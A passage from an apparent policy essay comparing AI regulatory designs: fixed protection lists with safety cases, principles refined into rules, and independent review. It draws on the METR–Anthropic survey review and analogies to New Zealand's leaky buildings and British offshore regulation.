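So far, outside review in AI has produced better documents, but nobody has shown that it has prevented an accident. After METR's spring review, Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey, and METR dropped two of its criticisms in an updated version. METR also recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

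### Combining lists, goals and outside review

Regulators can combine a list with an open duty by requiring fixed protections against known hazards and a safety case for everything else. The EU Code already pairs a list of specified risks with an open-ended search for others, and safeguards could be treated in a similar way. A developer would have to keep certain basic protections, such as security against the theft of its models, however good its other arguments were, so these protections would still apply if the safety case turned out to be poor. The danger is that companies and regulators concentrate on the fixed protections because they are easier to check.

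*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and others, recommends that governments begin mainly with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly build up their own expertise. They would add specific rules as good practice became clearer. For example, a regulator might first require "reliable evidence" about a model's research ability. After seeing surveys like Anthropic's, it could require developers to ask respondents for numerical probabilities and report every follow-up conversation.

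New Zealand did something like this after its buildings leaked. It retained the general goal of keeping water out but added a scoring system to its approved designs. Designers score each wall for features such as wind exposure, height and the width of the eaves, and a high score generally means the wall needs a drained cavity. Regulators learned from thousands of rotten houses which features mattered. AI regulators would have to learn mainly from tests and smaller incidents, because they cannot wait for a comparable number of catastrophes. Cotra's call for more published evidence is therefore important to this approach too.

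Independent review can support either design, and a second reviewer also helps. If each reviewer misses a serious flaw 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. Reviewers who share the same training, evidence and assumptions will both miss it more often than that, so adding a second one helps less.

These designs need different expertise and powers:

| Design | Expertise | Powers |
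|---|---|---|
| Minimum list with an open duty | Specialists who can keep the list current, and people who can judge a search for other hazards | To inspect records of the search and reject a poor one |
| Goals made more specific over time | Staff who can compare practices at several developers and recognise which ones work | To see those practices and turn them into binding rules without new legislation |
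| Independent review | Technical evaluators with no financial dependence on the developer | To see unredacted evidence and publish criticism, with an authority able to act on it |

The conflict between secrecy and review is easier to manage if more than one body sees the evidence. A reviewer could publish its conclusions with sensitive details removed, and a government agency bound by confidentiality could check the full version. The agency could then judge whether the redactions hid anything important without revealing research methods to competitors.

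A regulator would also need the power to act on what it read. A British offshore operator cannot start production if the regulator rejects its safety case. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having this power over AI, since it can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.
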